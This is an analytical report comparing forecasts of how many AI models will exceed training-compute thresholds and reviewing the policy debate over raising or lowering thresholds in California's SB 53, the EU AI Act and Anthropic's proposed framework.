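A month before Epoch's projection came out, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the same quantity to the end of 2028. They also used Epoch's data, but started from total training compute and divided it among models of different sizes, whereas Epoch starts from the largest run.

Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Above 10^26 they expected between 45 and 148, with a median of 81. Both their forecast and Epoch's show the count rising quickly, but Epoch's median reaches 80 about a year earlier, at the start of 2028. By the end of that year Epoch's median would be about 140, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

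Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date, counting any model whose compute is within a factor of ten of that run. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth, whereas the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises each year.

Epoch AI's input for models near the largest training run uses nearly the same definition and gives a lower number for 2030, 11 in the median scenario, though the aggressive scenario has 56. The historical trend is so weak that Epoch AI considered the long-run median of three models a year a reasonable prediction for any single year. The stability that Kumar and Manning found depends on the group of leading developers staying about the same size relative to the rest of the field.

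### The projections against the count so far

In its median projection, Epoch expected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. So far it has named only Grok-3, Grok 4 and, doubtfully, Claude Opus 4, all from 2025. Even in its conservative scenario, Epoch expected about 10 by the start of 2027.

Part of the gap comes from missing information. Epoch's last full list dates from mid-2025, and any of the eight models on it without a compute figure might have been large. Epoch based its projection on models with known compute, so if companies disclosed less, the count would fall short even if every expected training run took place. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the gap this explains. But secrecy can't explain the absence of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which the company says stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

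Steady growth of the largest training run is the assumption that recent data support least. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3's level in February 2025, it would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026 and would pass 7 × 10^27 by December. Yet in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run. The same summary gives a growth rate of about 5-fold a year since 2020 for frontier language models. That rate may describe the whole period fairly well, but it does not fit the period since Grok 4.

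Lack of money does not explain this. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) put Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing 3-fold a year. Data centres have also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. The projection requires about 3.9-fold, from a tripling of investment and a 1.3-fold gain in price-performance. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips across the industry is growing more slowly, but still by about 2.5-fold a year.

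The link between a company's hardware and its largest training run seems to have weakened. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the pause in large runs, gives two explanations: AI companies ran short of chips, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. According to an estimate by You for the article, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 altogether. Such a run would take at least two-fifths of OpenAI's chips away from research and serving customers. If the chip shortage explains the pause, large runs should resume as data centres open, and the median path might simply be late.

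Developers may also choose to delay large runs. Epoch AI did not model how regulation would affect the number of large runs, and the reasons it gave for a slowdown were all economic or physical. Anthropic has since postponed a large pretraining run until January 2027 as part of its effort to slow the frontier. In the reply to backslashN on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that this run would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov had previously expected a leading model of 2027 to use 6 × 10^27, though in the faster 8-bit format. If the new guess is right, the largest run a year and a half after Grok 4 would use only about three times as much compute as Grok 4 did.

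The second questionable assumption concerns algorithmic progress, which the projection does not model explicitly. Epoch AI left it out because it could either raise or lower investment. Better methods could make the next model more valuable and attract more money, but if AI abilities eventually level off, companies would reach that point and stop scaling sooner. At the time, estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress ranged from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later put models from different years on one scale of ability and estimated a rate of about 6-fold a year, faster than the 4.6-fold growth in compute that Epoch assumed.

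At such a rate, a developer can improve its models without a larger run, and the projection doesn't account for that choice. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the methods the company found in 2026 are three times as efficient. If so, Anthropic could now train an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP, right at the threshold. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects more gains of this kind as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow.

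A pause in the growth of the largest training runs affects the early projections proportionally more than the later ones. The early figures depend on a handful of models close in size to the largest run, so a year without growth at the top can remove most of the models from the count, as may have happened for 2026. The figure for 2030 depends more on how many notable models there are and how compute is distributed among them. If the median path runs a year late, the total at the start of 2030 would be about 140 instead of 235. But if developers use better algorithms to keep most of their models under 10^26, as Anthropic did in 2026, the distribution will differ from that of 2010–2024, and projections based on data from those years will overstate the count for as long as that continues.

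## How the data are used in debates over compute thresholds

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for California's frontier AI law. Anthropic gives this as a reason to lower the threshold. Epoch's projections support raising it, since they suggest a fixed threshold will soon cover more models than a regulator can handle.

### The rules

| Rule | Threshold | Effect above it | Status |
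|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10^23 FLOP | A model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose | In use since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | These duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a transparency report, and large developers have further duties | In force since January 2026 |
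| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations | The developer had to report to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, 2025 | 10^26 operations | The model could come under export controls | The government announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |

Neither EU threshold determines a model's status on its own. AlphaGo Zero used more than 10^23 FLOP, but it only plays Go, so it isn't general-purpose. Epoch's count of large-scale models is therefore not a count of the models that the guidelines cover. The EU can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

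CSIS traces the high thresholds in American bills to the 2023 executive order. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because the law counts integer operations too, a developer can't avoid it by switching to an integer format. The most demanding duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

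California's legislature added the revenue test to protect startups. The threshold began at $100 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and had risen to $500 million by a later committee analysis. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, so changing the 10^26 figure requires a new law.

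New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 inspired both. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also used 10^26, combined with a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, if that other model was above the threshold and the distillation had a compute cost above $5 million.

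### Who uses Epoch's data

Epoch's data have entered this debate largely through other researchers' work. Kumar and Manning used the data to forecast how many models the EU threshold and the Diffusion Framework would cover, and Stanford's AI Index uses them to describe the industry. People who inform policymakers therefore rely on the data, but that isn't evidence that the data shaped any law. Epoch's list of models above 10^23 FLOP can't have influenced the first thresholds, because Epoch created it in response to the executive order and the EU AI Act.

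### The case for raising the threshold

Epoch AI argues in its projection report that training compute is a useful proxy for what a model can do, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. But the largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI says that within a few years 10^26 could become "difficult to operate as a regulatory threshold", and regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

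The law firm Orrick raised a similar concern about SB 53 in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), noting that better computing technology and continued investment could bring more developers under a law designed for a few rich companies. To keep pace with the 4.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch assumed, SB 53's threshold would have to rise tenfold every 18 months, reaching 10^27 by mid-2027.

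Epoch AI acknowledges that the link between compute and capability has weakened. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. More pretraining reliably meant a bigger model, more data and stronger capabilities. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, such as synthetic data, reasoning post-training and distillation, which can use a lot of compute that regulations often don't count.

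Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distil it into a smaller model. The smaller model might have most of the larger one's abilities, but it would be below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if a regulator counted only its own training.

Growth in frontier training compute is also less certain than it was, because Epoch has not identified a training run larger than that of Grok 4, released in July 2025.

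A third weakness is that a regulator's workload may not grow in proportion to the number of models. Under SB 53, a developer must produce a transparency report for each new frontier model, but a large developer writes only one safety framework for the whole company. If five large developers each release ten models, the regulator reads 50 reports but checks only five frameworks. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP is also concentrated in a few companies. Five of its 12 developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) built 23 of its 33 models.

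Kumar and Manning's moving threshold, a tenth of the largest training run to date, would rise as runs grow, without a new law each time. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, based on Epoch's estimate. But xAI's competitors don't know how much compute Grok 4 used, so they couldn't be sure whether the law applied to them. If Epoch's estimate were three times too high, this threshold would also be three times too high.

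### The case for lowering it

Algorithmic progress supports the opposite conclusion, because it makes the models just below a fixed threshold more capable every year. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 FLOP in about 15 months.

Progress may be slower than that. The Washington think tank CNAS projected that the cost of training a model with a given level of capability would fall by a factor of 1,000 in five years, or about fourfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't reduce the number of operations. If computing speed per dollar grows 1.3-fold each year, as Epoch assumes, better methods account for a threefold yearly gain. The drop from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would then take about two years.

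The threshold may need to rise or fall, depending on its purpose. New abilities usually appear first in the leading models, so a regulator who mainly wants early warning of them could raise the threshold as those models use more compute. A regulator concerned about one dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, would have to cover every model that has it, including cheaper ones that come later. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which fits the second purpose better. According to the bill's text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose such risks, and the state may then need further legislation.

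The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also warned that efficiency gains could put more capable and riskier models under 10^26 FLOP. It gave the example of DeepSeek, whose latest models were outside SB 53's scope. US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Compute doesn't measure the strength of a model's safeguards. Even a threshold ten times lower would probably have missed these models, since no DeepSeek model was on Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

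Algorithmic progress also makes it harder to enforce international agreements that rely on monitoring computing clusters. On LessWrong, backslashN mentioned Plan A, a proposal that assumed developers could safely publish new algorithms if someone monitored every cluster large enough to use them. With Epoch's figures for the H100 chip, 40% utilisation and a 100-day run, training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 chips. At 10^25 FLOP it takes about 2,900, which cost roughly $100 million. Many more organisations can afford a cluster of that size, and it is easier to hide.

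### Anthropic's proposal

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for exempting startups and smaller companies. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 keeps an exemption but sets a lower compute threshold. Anthropic (2026) proposed that the rules cover developers who meet both of these conditions:

- they develop models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

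Covered developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and give an independent evaluator access. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

Sam McCandlish explained Anthropic's reasoning in December, according to IT之家. The company had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish now thought that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, and said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. A real incident would be stronger evidence than any projection, but IT之家 doesn't name the model or give its training compute, so it isn't clear whether a 10^25 threshold would have covered it. McCandlish also wanted regulators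 to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers, which makes the proposal more credible. But the company already publishes a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so similar legal duties would burden it less than they would a competitor that does neither. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic has previously used its support for regulation to set itself apart from competitors.

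David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticised a 10^25 FLOP threshold on November 30, 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation. Sacks said the threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also said it was about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOP.

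Public data don't support that second claim. The largest training run known to Epoch used about half of 10^27 FLOP, and four days later Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models were under 10^26 FLOP, less than ten times the proposed threshold. Some companies may have trained larger models without disclosing their compute, but no published estimate confirms this.

The objection about smaller developers is somewhat persuasive against a threshold based on compute alone, because Epoch's 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP include Inflection and Mistral, which are far smaller than Google or Meta. It is less persuasive against Anthropic's June proposal, which would cover only developers that also meet the revenue or spending test. The Next Web expected the proposal to cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. That list may be too short, since Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei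 also have models above 10^25 FLOP and probably spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. However, a US law might not apply to ByteDance and Huawei, which are Chinese.

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using compute more modestly, to identify models that deserve a closer look. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would help decide what safeguards it needed. Regulators would also update the threshold and combine it with other measures. A threshold used this way is safer to set too low than too high, because a dangerous model below it might get no official scrutiny, while the developer of a harmless model above it would only have to do some tests and paperwork.

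*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 because the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test give the law a clear and narrow scope for now, but says its definition of a frontier model could be better.

Capability tests would come closer to measuring danger, but nobody can run them before a model exists, while a developer can calculate planned compute before training starts. This difference matters in California because the yearly review of SB 53 must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and how simple that is to determine, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department says the first review is due by January 1, 2027.

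AI companies are also discussing pretraining loss as a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would still let a developer improve a model that way.

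California may rely less on any threshold for model size. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Such a limit could apply regardless of how much compute the successor needed, which would address McCandlish's point about the speed of research.

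### Outside estimates as evidence

California's review must also consider whether anyone besides the developer can verify that the law covers a model. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify. Epoch has a compute figure for only 38% of the models in its database, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from half to twice SB 53's threshold. Such an estimate could prompt a regulator to question the company, but the regulator would need the company's own records to prove that the law applied. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish audited accounts.

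Even an accurate estimate might not show which developers SB 53 covers, because Epoch can list only publicly known models. The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts to train a frontier model, so a company could have legal duties for an internal model that never appears in Epoch's count.

SB 53 also counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the law's threshold. An outside estimate based only on the model's size and pretraining data would fall below the threshold.

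Epoch doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately, but SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified frontier model. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company modifying the model would need to know Meta's figure to tell whether it had crossed that limit.
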